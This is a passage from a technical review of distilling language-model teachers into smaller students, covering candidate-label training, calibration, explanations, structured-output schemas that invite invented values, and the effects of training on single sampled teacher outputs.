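$$p_i = \theta\,q_i + (\phi-\theta)\,\bar q_i + (1-\phi)\,u$$

Here $q_i$ is the example's own target, $\bar q_i$ is the average target of all examples in the same true category, and $u$ gives every label the same probability. The number $\theta$ measures how much the model memorizes individual targets, and $\phi-\theta$ measures how much it relies on similar examples.

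Let $R_{c,c'}$ be the share of examples from category $c$ that carry the label $c'$. The teacher, or a student trained on its top label, classifies everything correctly if, for every category and every wrong label,

$$R_{c,c} > R_{c,c'} + \frac{\theta}{\phi-\theta}$$

For a student trained on the top two labels, it is enough that the true label is more common than any single wrong one ($R_{c,c} > R_{c,c'}$). With ten categories and errors spread evenly, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

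For example, suppose that 55% of description questions are labelled correctly, 25% are labelled "numeric value" and 20% are labelled "entity", with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.8$. For a question wrongly labelled "numeric value", the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.38 and "description" 0.36, so its top answer is wrong but its top two include the right one. A student trained on the top two gives "description" 0.43 and "numeric value" 0.37. It answers correctly because "description" is on the list for every description question, while the other label varies.

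The theorem is weaker evidence for CanDist than it seems. The advantage of using two labels comes entirely from the extra term $\theta/(\phi-\theta)$, where $\theta$ equals $(1-a)/(Cm\lambda+1-a)$, $a$ is the similarity within a category, $m$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight penalty. The theorem assumes that $m$ grows without limit. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, $\theta$ then goes to zero and the two conditions become the same, so the advantage survives only if the penalty weakens as the data grow. The theorem also assumes a student that uses equal weights throughout, and that version did worse than single labels on Banking77.

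A language model's errors also depend on more than the true category. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) studied labels that a language model gave to scientific papers in a citation network, and found regions within categories where the labels were unreliable. In one cluster of 206 papers, where two categories overlapped, it estimated the annotator's reliability for one of them at only 0.20. In such a region, a wrong label can easily be more common than the right one, even if the right one is more common across the whole category.

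An earlier version of Jeong and Chung's paper, *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (2024), tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network whose features stayed fixed. The researchers replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones, and compared top-two labels with up to three rounds of ordinary distillation. Accuracy, in percent, was:

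| Wrong labels | Teacher | Ordinary distillation, best round | Top two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.2 | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| 75% | 47.7 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| 80% | 42.7 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| 85% | 35.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

In Jeong and Chung's experiment, two labels were clearly better than one only when at least 80% of the labels were wrong. In Xia and colleagues' six tasks, GPT-3.5's single labels were wrong for 5% to 38% of the training examples. GPT-3.5's errors are less random than those in Jeong and Chung's experiment, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but that experiment is poor support for using lists of labels at ordinary error rates.

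The theorem is also only about accuracy, and its student would be badly calibrated. The formula gives the right label a probability of $\phi/2 + (1-\phi)/C$, which can never exceed one half. In the example above, the student is right about every description question, but with a confidence of 0.43. This severe underconfidence is expected, because the student is trained to split its probability equally between a right label and a wrong one.

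### Is the student less overconfident?

CanDist lets the teacher name several labels instead of forcing it to choose one, but a list preserves only part of the teacher's uncertainty. "Description or numeric value" could mean that the teacher gives the two labels almost equal probability or that it gives the first 95%. With "add if unsure", the TREC lists averaged 1.07 labels, so at least 93% of them contained just one label, which shows no uncertainty and is the same as an ordinary hard label. In one experiment, Xia and colleagues collected 40 lists per question and counted how often each label appeared. Those counts could have served as soft labels, but the researchers used them only to decide which labels to keep.

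The teacher's list doesn't favour any particular split of probability between the candidates, so under reweighting the student's own predictions determine its confidence. In the earlier example, the targets were 0.75 and 0.25 and the student's probabilities were 0.30 and 0.10, so the gradients are −0.45 and −0.15. Training raises both scores, and raises the leading one faster. Once the student has moved all its probability onto the two candidates, its probabilities equal the targets and the gradient is zero, whether the split is 0.55 to 0.45 or 0.99 to 0.01.

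Sharpening does favour one label. A student that gives two labels probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 gets a target of 0.78 for the leading one. When it reaches 0.78, the target rises again, and this continues towards certainty unless the labels are exactly tied. The last step gives the student's own confident predictions back to it as hard labels, even though they contradict the teacher. These steps could well make the student as overconfident as ordinary training does. Together, sharpening, choosing reliable examples within each category and adding confident cases raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on TREC and 0.8 on Banking77, so a developer who cares about calibration could leave them out while losing little accuracy.

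The accuracy gains may come from cleaner hard labels rather than from preserved uncertainty. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) analyses a simple two-category problem in which a linear classifier learns repeatedly from its own predictions. It concludes that most of the improvement came from hard labels that the model had corrected. The problem doesn't involve candidate lists, so this is only suggestive evidence about CanDist.

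Researchers have tested the calibration of models trained on label lists, but not with a language model as the teacher. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which each example is a group of items, such as the segments of a recording, with one candidate list for the whole group. On birdsong with one false label per list, three earlier methods were right 74% to 78% of the time, but their confidence was below 0.25. Their ECEs were between 0.58 and 0.61, almost entirely because of underconfidence.

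Tang and colleagues changed the loss so that it adjusts the model strongly while the leading candidate is close to the runner-up and less once the margin is wide. This cut the ECE to between 0.05 and 0.08 and raised accuracy to about 80%. It worked less well with longer lists. On images of clothing in five categories, the ECE was about 0.05 with one false label per list and about 0.2 with three. The team also adapted two standard calibration losses to candidate lists. One made the model underconfident and the other made it overconfident, so the effect of list training on confidence depends heavily on the loss.

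*Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) reports, in what it calls a preliminary analysis, that its own method had the lowest ECE of the partial-label methods it compared on CIFAR-10. Neither paper's results can replace a test of CanDist, which uses a different loss and has a pretrained language model as its student. Even if CanDist proved well calibrated, the candidate lists might not be the reason, because it also trains with mixup, which can improve calibration by itself. FreeAL uses mixup too, so comparing the two methods' ECEs and Brier scores would be a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the lists.

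CanDist's reweighting also assumes that the student's probabilities are a good guide to which candidate is right. *Calibrated Disambiguation for Partial Multi-label Learning* (2026) treats this as a calibration problem. After each pass through the training data, the method converts the model's confidence in each candidate into an estimate of how reliable that candidate is, then uses these estimates as weights in the next pass. It is designed for tasks where several candidates can be right at once, which arguably fits the pH question better than CanDist's assumption of a single true label.

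## Do explanations and structured outputs make a student more reliable?

A list of candidate labels gives a student no reason to prefer one label to another. A structured output can, because the teacher adds an explanation of its answer and a quotation that supports it, each in its own field. Suppose a student has to answer customers' questions from a television manual, and someone asks which picture mode suits a bright room and how many watts it uses. A teacher could supply this training record (the content is invented):

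```
{
  "evidence": "Dynamic makes the picture brighter in well-lit rooms.",
  "explanation": "The room is bright, and Dynamic is meant for bright rooms.",
  "mode": "Dynamic",
  "power_watts": null
}
```

The record is in JSON, a text format that software can read. A schema specifies which fields a record must have and what each may contain, such as one of four picture modes or a number. Here `null` means the value isn't in the manual.

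| Part of the record | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Valid format | Software cannot read the answer, for example because a field is missing |
| Evidence | A faithfulness hallucination, such as a mode the manual never mentions |
| Explanation | A mistake in reasoning, such as choosing a mode meant for dark rooms |
| A permitted null | An invented power figure |

Software can easily check that the quotation appears in the manual, but not that it supports the answer. The record also doesn't limit the student's confidence, because SFT treats "Dynamic" as a hard label no matter how unsure the teacher was.

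### Do explanations reduce overconfidence?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust LLMs?*, proposed using explanations to reduce overconfidence. They had GPT-4 answer multiple-choice and sentiment questions step by step, kept the explanations that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter students, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both students on the answers alone. When tested, each student gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

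The researchers reported accuracy, ECE and the share of all answers that were wrong but given with confidence above 80%. That last figure falls whenever a student makes fewer mistakes, even if it is just as sure of the ones it still makes. The third column below therefore divides that figure by the error rate, which gives the share of mistakes made with high confidence. Each cell lists the result for training on answers alone, followed by the result for training on explanations.

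| Student and dataset | Accuracy | Mistakes with confidence above 80% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TruthfulQA | 28.7% → 76.5% | 100% → 100% | 0.663 → 0.324 |
| Vicuna, financial news | 43.4% → 83.4% | 99% → 96% | 0.534 → 0.118 |
| Vicuna, Twitter posts | 72.8% → 74.3% | 99% → 45% | 0.206 → 0.087 |
| Llama 2, app reviews | 78.7% → 82.4% | 56% → 79% | 0.139 → 0.039 |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 61.8% → 72.7% | 91% → 84% | 0.309 → 0.185 |

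The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed mainly because accuracy rose. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2's ECE halved, although every remaining mistake had a confidence above 80%. The clearest exception is Vicuna on Twitter posts, where its accuracy barely changed but its confidence in wrong answers fell sharply. On average, explanations cut the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident by 12 percentage points, and about 10 of those points would have come from the higher accuracy alone.

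Yang and colleagues argue that small models are overconfident because they lack knowledge, and that the explanations supply it. But Vicuna did fairly well after training on only 16 explanations, too few to teach it much, so they may mainly have shown it how to approach the task. On a set of school science questions, both kinds of fine-tuning made Vicuna less accurate and worse calibrated.

Explanations did worse on accuracy in a broader test, reducing it on 11 of 18 tasks compared with training on answers alone, though they improved ECE on 12. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on either answers alone or explanations followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers again kept only those that reached the right answer. To measure the student's confidence, they sampled ten answers to each test question and took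 the share that matched the most common answer.

Mathematics benefited most, with accuracy up by more than 40 points on all four datasets. On these and a set of hard science questions, training on answers alone had raised the model's average ECE from 0.12 to 0.51. With explanations, it was 0.06. Across the tasks, the changes in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97, and the researchers fitted this line:

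$$\text{reduction in ECE} = 0.75 \times \text{gain in accuracy} + 0.046$$

If explanations raise accuracy by 40 points, the line predicts that ECE will fall by about 0.35. If accuracy doesn't change, ECE should still fall by about 0.05, and if accuracy drops by more than 6 points, calibration should get worse. Explanations therefore seem to improve calibration slightly on their own, but most of the improvement comes with higher accuracy.

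Training on explanations did the most harm on tasks that need little reasoning. In one example from TREC, a dataset for classifying questions by type, the student was given "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" It explained that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the correct label was "human". Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the student trained on explanations was wrong and the one trained on answers was right. In 75 the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it merely restated the problem. Replacing the explanations with meaningless placeholders of the same length removed the harm, so the harm came from their content rather than their length.

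Learning from a teacher's reasoning can also change how sure a student sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a distilled reasoning model used more decisive language than its teacher.

### Explanations written to fit the answer

Yang, Zhu and their colleagues had the teacher work towards an answer, then discarded the failed attempts. Developers who already have good answers sometimes take a shortcut by giving the teacher the answer and asking it for an explanation. The student then learns from explanations that the teacher wrote with the answer in its prompt, but has to write its own without being given the answer.

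Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly such explanations depend on the answer, which they call anchoring. Lexical anchoring is the overlap between the words of the explanation and those of the answer, leaving out words already in the question. Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in entropy at each token when the model can see the answer:

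$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \Bigl[H(\cdot\mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot\mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Bigr]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, $R_{<t}$ is the explanation so far, $|R|$ is its length and $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict when the explanation is given. If the explanation reduces the answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability) from 2 bits per token to 1.5, the score is 0.25.

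Telling the teacher not to reveal the answer slightly reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues had more success when the teacher first wrote an outline that named the steps, such as "retrieve" or "check", but left out their results. They then tested a schema in which the model filled in a field for each step and a program assembled the text. The scores below are normalized, and lower is better.

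| Type of anchoring | Outline and explanation in ordinary prose | Schema fields |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 35.6 | 26.5 |
| Trajectory | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Probabilistic | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The schema improved the most superficial measure and worsened the other two. The text also became choppy, with 54% of paragraphs containing only one sentence, compared with 2% in ordinary prose. The researchers suggest that each field encourages the model to justify a single step instead of continuing an argument. These scores measure the explanations, not students trained on them, so they don't show how much the fields would harm a student.

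Training on answer-aware explanations can make a student much less accurate. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems in a mathematics competition before such training and 33.3% afterwards. With outlines, it solved 40.0%, or 44.2% if the researchers first trained the teacher to write them. Most of the training questions were general, so unsuitable data probably explains part of the drop, but not the difference between the methods. The paper doesn't test whether the students became overconfident.

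### Training a student to answer from a source

The most relevant experiment on unsupported statements is in *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025). Lewis, White and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. One training set had 534 questions written by crowdworkers, with answers by Llama 3 itself. Two synthetic sets had 416 questions and answers each, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Llama 3, which allows a comparison of distillation with training on the model's own output.

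Three annotators judged each model's answers to 100 test questions. Half the questions came from the crowdworkers and half from internet forums, and the manual often lacked answers to the forum questions. The last column counts both good answers and appropriate admissions that the manual had no answer.

| Model | Hallucinations | Appropriate "I don't know" | All good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
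| Llama 3, not fine-tuned | 13 | 24 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 29 | 88 |
| Crowdsourced questions, answers corrected by hand | 14 | 21 | 69 |
| Crowdsourced questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 19 | 70 |
| Synthetic data from GPT-4o | 9 | 22 | 78 |
| Synthetic data from Llama 3 | 7 | 26 | 82 |
| Synthetic data from Llama 3, plus unanswerable examples | 6 | 31 | 91 |

Students trained on synthetic data hallucinated less than those trained on crowdsourced questions, and the stronger teacher gave no advantage. But GPT-4o also corrected Llama 3's synthetic answers, so the student trained on them still had help from a teacher. The test is also small, so even a fall from 13 to 6 hallucinations could be chance, and the difference between 9 and 7 is negligible. However, the last student gave significantly more good responses than the original Llama 3.

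Lewis and colleagues suspect that a student learns better from familiar text, meaning text to which it already assigns a high probability. For each passage, they calculated how much less probable GPT-4o's question and answer were under Llama 3 than Llama 3's own. They then built two training sets, one from relatively familiar examples and the other from unfamiliar ones, with half of each set coming from each model. On the 534 crowdsourced questions, an automatic check found support in the manual for 91.0% of claims from the student trained on familiar examples and 88.3% of claims from the other student. The difference was significant, but the unfamiliar answers may also have been worse in other ways.

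To create the unanswerable examples, the researchers paired 100 questions with the wrong passages and had Llama 3 respond. One question about selecting Dynamic mode was paired with a passage about video compression, and the target response said that the passage contained no information about selecting that mode. The student trained on these examples correctly responded "I don't know" five more times than the same student trained without them, and it never declined a question that its passage could answer. An "I don't know" response in prose is equivalent to a null value in a structured output. However, none of the students had to quote the manual, so the experiment doesn't show whether an evidence field would reduce hallucination further.

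### Valid format, wrong content

Training can make a small model much better at following a schema. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to convert ordinary text into JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 126,000 of the training examples, and a language model checked that every value could reasonably be inferred from the text. Without this check, the student would also learn any values the teacher had made up.

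Fine-tuning raised the share of Llama 3.2 1B's outputs that followed the schema from 9.6% to 88.9%. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B reached 98.2%, compared with 74.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary prompt. Mistral also scored higher for content, measured by how similar the values were in meaning to the correct ones (92.9% against 73.9%). This is not clear evidence that the student understood the texts better, because a missing field scores zero for content, so format errors lower both scores. On one dataset, for example, Claude followed the schema only 11.8% of the time and scored 9.4% for content.

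Constrained decoding can enforce a schema without any training. At each step, it assigns zero probability to every token that would break the schema. The content may still be wrong. In the SLOT experiments, Qwen2.5 14B got a perfect format score with each of two constrained-decoding tools on the same dataset, but its content score was 79.3% with one and 53.5% with the other.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models, and with constraints it was 100% for all five. Constraints also corrected some content errors. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, but gave the right values when forced to write them as numbers.

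Other errors remained. In one task, a model had to search the web and then send an email, but the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, only ever requested the search. The schema required at least one action, so the incomplete output was valid. Llama 3.2 1B requested both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Chavan concludes that the remaining errors depend on model size. With the better tool, content accuracy was 0.943 for the smallest model and 1.000 for the two largest. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the whole gap comes from one of the 14 tasks, the search-and-email task, on which the smallest model scored 0.2.

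Training for format can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on JSON examples, which raised its share of valid outputs on their benchmark from 36% to 61%. But the model's score on competition mathematics, with answers in JSON, fell from 85.6% to 63.8%. With reinforcement learning that rewarded valid output, 80% of outputs were valid and the mathematics score was 88.0%. A developer who only needs valid JSON may therefore do better with constrained decoding or reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

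### Why a required field can invite invention

Suppose a model has to record a customer's mood from a support ticket that doesn't reveal it. The model gives "not stated" a probability of 0.90, "frustrated" 0.05, "neutral" 0.04 and "pleased" 0.01. If the schema doesn't allow "not stated", constrained decoding removes that option and rescales the rest, so "frustrated" rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and the model outputs it. A student trained on that record would learn the guess as a hard label.

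Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the effect of required fields directly. He gave 13 models social-media posts that displayed the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. Only the format of the answer changed. The table gives the percentage of responses that invented a reaction, for five of the models:

| Model | Prose | JSON with "insufficient evidence" allowed | JSON with required fields |
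|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |

Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time the fields were required. Opus did so less often because it usually refused to fill in the form, which would stop most software from using its output. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of their responses. Many also invented one when answering in prose, so the form was not the only cause.

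The type of field also matters. Usman tested GPT-5.5 on 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in that field that none was available. A fixed-choice field therefore needs an explicit "not stated" option more than a free-text field does.

A minimum list length can have the same effect. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to extract items from documents that contained fewer than the schema's minimum. One email contained a single request, but the schema asked for at least three, so a model added another sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". These are the shares of lists with too many items:

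| Condition | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum stated in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Allowing "N/A" helped considerably, but the two smallest models rarely used it and still padded 83% and 90% of their lists. Another remedy was to state the minimum without enforcing it and say that shorter lists were acceptable. This removed the extra padding on average, but the models then missed 24% of the true items, up from 17% with no minimum.

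These results also show the limits of an evidence field. When the schema stated a minimum number of items, 47% of the surplus items passed a check that they occurred in the document. "Thanks, Alan" is a genuine quotation but not a request, so a check on evidence has to test whether the quotation supports the claim.

Developers often return an invalid output to the model with an error message, which can make the output worse. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were too short, the share of lists with too many items rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who used such retries to collect a teacher's records would probably replace honest short lists with padded ones and train the student on those.

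Neither Usman nor Barali and Paudel trained a model, so their results don't show what a student would learn from records with null values. But small models rarely return null when a schema merely allows it, so a student probably needs examples where null is the right answer, like Lewis and colleagues' mismatched passages.

The student's tests also need to reward correct nulls. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex documents, separates omissions, where a model leaves out a value that the document contains, from hallucinations, where it supplies a value when the correct answer is null. Another benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), covers business documents. It gives credit for a correct null and penalizes an invented value. However, when the document contains the value, a null scores the same as a wrong answer, so the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe remains.

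## What is lost when the student learns only from the teacher's text?

Developers can often get only text from a teacher, such as candidate lists, explanations and filled-in forms. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a "black-box" teacher as one whose token probabilities, internal states and weights are all unavailable. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that developers have to distil such a teacher through text alone.

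Suppose a teacher answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If a developer saves only one answer, the saved text doesn't show how often the teacher would have given the other. SFT treats the saved answer as a hard label, and a student that fits it exactly becomes almost certain of it. If ten students each learn from a separate draw, about six will almost always answer A and about four will almost always answer B. The teacher's uncertainty then shows up only as disagreement between students.

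A student trained on single draws from the teacher becomes too narrow only if it fits each draw individually. Over many questions that the student can't tell apart, the draws average out, as annotators' hard labels do, and pull it towards a probability of 0.6 for A.

This averaging also requires the developer to sample the answers at random. Many developers instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, or beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one it finds. Either method would produce A for all of these questions, and adding more questions wouldn't help.

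### Do single draws average out?

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, tested this difference during pretraining. They wanted to store a teacher's probabilities in advance, but a full set for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. They therefore kept only a few tokens at each position, either the most probable ones or a random sample from the teacher's distribution. The students had 300 million parameters and the teacher had three billion. The students' ECEs were:

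| Tokens kept per position (approximate) | Most probable tokens | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

A student trained on all the probabilities had an ECE of 0.007, so a random sample of two or three tokens was nearly as good for calibration. Keeping the most probable tokens made students overconfident because it inflates the teacher's probabilities. If $K$ is the set of tokens kept, the gradient for one of them is

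$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \Bigl(\sum_{j\in K} q_j\Bigr)p_i - q_i$$

This reaches zero when $p_i$ equals $q_i$ divided by the total probability of the kept tokens. If the teacher gives a token 0.50 and the kept tokens hold 0.80 in total, the student learns to give it 0.625. Greedy text is the extreme case because only one token is kept, so its target is 1.

Students trained on the single token that came next in the training text were also well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01. One sampled token per position can therefore be enough for good calibration, but these students were trained on ten billion tokens. Fine-tuning usually uses far less text and often repeats it several times.

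*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) provides evidence that students fit individual answers in that setting. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. With more passes through the data, the model solved more test problems on a single try but fewer when it had 256 or more tries. This would be expected if training concentrates the model's probability on one answer per problem, including problems where that answer is wrong. The answers came from the dataset, not a teacher, but SFT treats both as hard labels. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that one more pass can also considerably change how useful a fine-tuned model's confidence scores are.

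Some evidence also suggests that training on a teacher's text does not narrow the student's output. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one response per problem for five passes and found that it wrote more distinct correct solutions to competition problems than before training. However, this compares the student with its earlier self, and its teacher may have been even more varied.

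### Uncertainty within and between students

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers, and used it to teach ten copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller model. They distinguish inter-student uncertainty, which is how much separately trained students differ, from intra-student uncertainty, which is how much one student's answers vary. Ideally, separately trained students would agree with each other, and each would be as varied as the teacher. In the A-or-B example, students that memorize single draws disagree with each other, and each varies less than the teacher.

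The paper compares three ways of using $k$ answers from the teacher to each question. The baseline, multi-response distillation, trains the student on all of them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_i$ is the teacher's $i$-th answer. For short answers such as A and B, this is the same as training on a soft label made from the observed frequencies. Three As and two Bs give targets of 0.6 and 0.4.

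Cui and Pei propose two remedies of their own, averaging and variance-weighting. Averaging replaces the $k$ answers with their mean, $\mu_T$. If the answers are numbers with variance $\sigma_T^2$, the mean has a variance of only $\sigma_T^2/k$. Variance-weighting goes further and mixes in the student's own mean answer, $\mu_S$, giving more weight to whichever model varies less:

$$\hat y = w\,\mu_T + (1-w)\,\mu_S, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}$$

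If the teacher's variance is 1 and the student's is 3, the teacher gets a weight of 0.75. Cui and Pei prove that these weights minimize the target's variance, but the target can still be wrong. A student that makes the same mistake every time has little variance, so the formula would give its mistake a large weight.

The proofs cover linear regression, where every output is a number. Cui and Pei also report results for averaging and variance-weighting with GPT-2's answers, but they don't explain how to average sentences. They compared answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the table, similarity to the true answer is the cosine similarity between embeddings, and variation is the average distance between ten answers from the same student. The last column shows how well the teacher's variation on each question predicts the student's ($R^2$, where 1 is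 perfect).

| Training | Similarity to true answer | Variation | Match with teacher's variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.319 | 0.678 | 0.071 |
| Five, multi-response | 0.353 | 0.657 | 0.138 |
| Five, averaging | 0.365 | 0.641 | 0.144 |
| Five, variance-weighting | 0.365 | 0.644 | 0.152 |
| BioASQ's own answers, no teacher | not reported | 0.505 | 0.151 |

Simply training on five responses produced about three quarters of the improvement in similarity. Variance-weighting did no better than averaging, although the paper says it brought the largest gains.

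The results for uncertainty are weaker. The variance between separately trained students rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017, although the remedies were meant to make the students agree more. Each student's answers also became less varied, when the aim was to preserve their variety. The student's variation followed the teacher's more closely than with one response, but no more closely than when the student was trained without the teacher.

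Cui and Pei conclude that extra responses reduce hallucination, but they infer this from the similarity scores and do not check whether any statement is true. An answer that names the wrong gene can have an embedding close to that of the correct answer. Even the best similarity score is low. Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. Larger models might gain more or less from extra responses.

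### Were the students narrower than the teacher?

The paper's evidence on narrowing is mixed. In one experiment, with 1,000 answers sampled from each model, the student's answers were noticeably less spread out than the teacher's. In another, with 20 answers from each model, the students' answers were very slightly more spread out.

They say the difference arose because all the students in the later experiment learned from the same saved answers, so the teacher had no uncertainty during training. This isn't convincing, because each student saw one answer per question in both experiments, and whether other students saw the same answer shouldn't affect how varied a student's own answers are.

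Their theorem states that if the students' combined distribution has no more entropy than the teacher's, then the students' average entropy is no higher than the teacher's. In the A-or-B example, the combined distribution is 60/40, with an entropy of 0.67, the same as the teacher's, while each student's entropy is zero. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes most of what it concludes and allows students that are exactly as varied as their teacher.

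Cui and Pei dismiss the result that shows narrowing most clearly. They trained simple classifiers on only the teacher's most probable label for each example, the classification equivalent of greedily decoded text. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data, mean entropy fell from 0.80 for a logistic-regression teacher to 0.41 for its student, while accuracy was almost identical (71.8% and 71.7%). Entropy also fell by about half with small neural networks.

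Cui and Pei call these differences insignificant because the two models' entropies overlap within one standard deviation. But that standard deviation measures how much entropy varies between test examples. The averages cover 10,000 examples, enough to rule out the chance selection of examples as the cause of the differences. The Covertype student became much more confident without becoming more accurate, so if its teacher was calibrated, the student was overconfident. As expected, the change was small on datasets where the teacher was already nearly certain.

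### Hallucinated translations

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) ran a larger test and counted some hallucinations directly. They used 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five translation directions. A large teacher learned from the original translations, and a smaller student learned from the teacher's greedy translations of the same sentences. A baseline model of the student's size learned directly from the original translations.

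The students translated better than the baselines but also hallucinated more. Dankers and Raunak counted two kinds of hallucination. In an oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats the same two words at least ten times, as one student did with the German for "as a rule". In a natural hallucination, it gives the same translation for at least five different sentences, with a quality check to exclude genuine paraphrases. Oscillatory hallucinations were 31% more common in students than in baselines on average, though the increase varied widely and there was none in Polish-to-English translation. Natural hallucinations were 14% more common.

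The absolute rates are low. In English-to-German translation, oscillatory hallucinations rose from 14 to 21 per 100,000 translations, and natural ones from 0.56% to 0.65%. The paper also reports that students hallucinated most on web text from outside the training set, but in its figures the students produced more oscillatory hallucinations than the baseline in only three of the five translation directions.

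Students also memorized more than baselines did. Dankers and Raunak measured how often a model produced the whole training translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. Students did this 57% more often than baselines, even though the teacher's text contained only 18% of the original translations. Such memorization can add content that the source doesn't support. Given only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team", one student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the word for football had been cut off.

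Having only one text per sentence doesn't fully explain these failures. When the teacher used a wider beam search, which still gives one text per sentence, oscillatory hallucinations fell below the baseline's rate, but natural hallucinations stayed well above it. Dankers and Raunak therefore advise against using greedy text for distillation.

The researchers also briefly fine-tuned the teacher on 500,000 sentences that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the training data. Students trained from this teacher had 59% fewer oscillatory hallucinations, with almost no change in translation quality. Fine-tuning the teacher on random sentences didn't help.

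The study didn't train a student on the teacher's probabilities, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from losing them. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* compared training on text with training on soft labels for ordinary text, but it measured memorization, not hallucination. Students trained on the teacher's greedy text and students trained on its soft labels each memorized 0.07% of a million training examples, compared with 0.17% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the student trained on text memorized 50 examples that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary student had not, while the soft-label student memorized 18. Text alone therefore passed on more of the teacher's peculiarities, but these numbers are very small, and distillation reduced memorization overall, whereas in translation it increased it.

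### What extra samples recover

*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) trained students on up to ten teacher translations of each sentence. The languages were English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, and the students had about 5% as many parameters as the main teacher. Beam search generally produced better students than random sampling when each sentence had one translation, but with ten, sampling usually produced better students on a small training set of 100,000 sentences, even though the sampled translations were individually worse.

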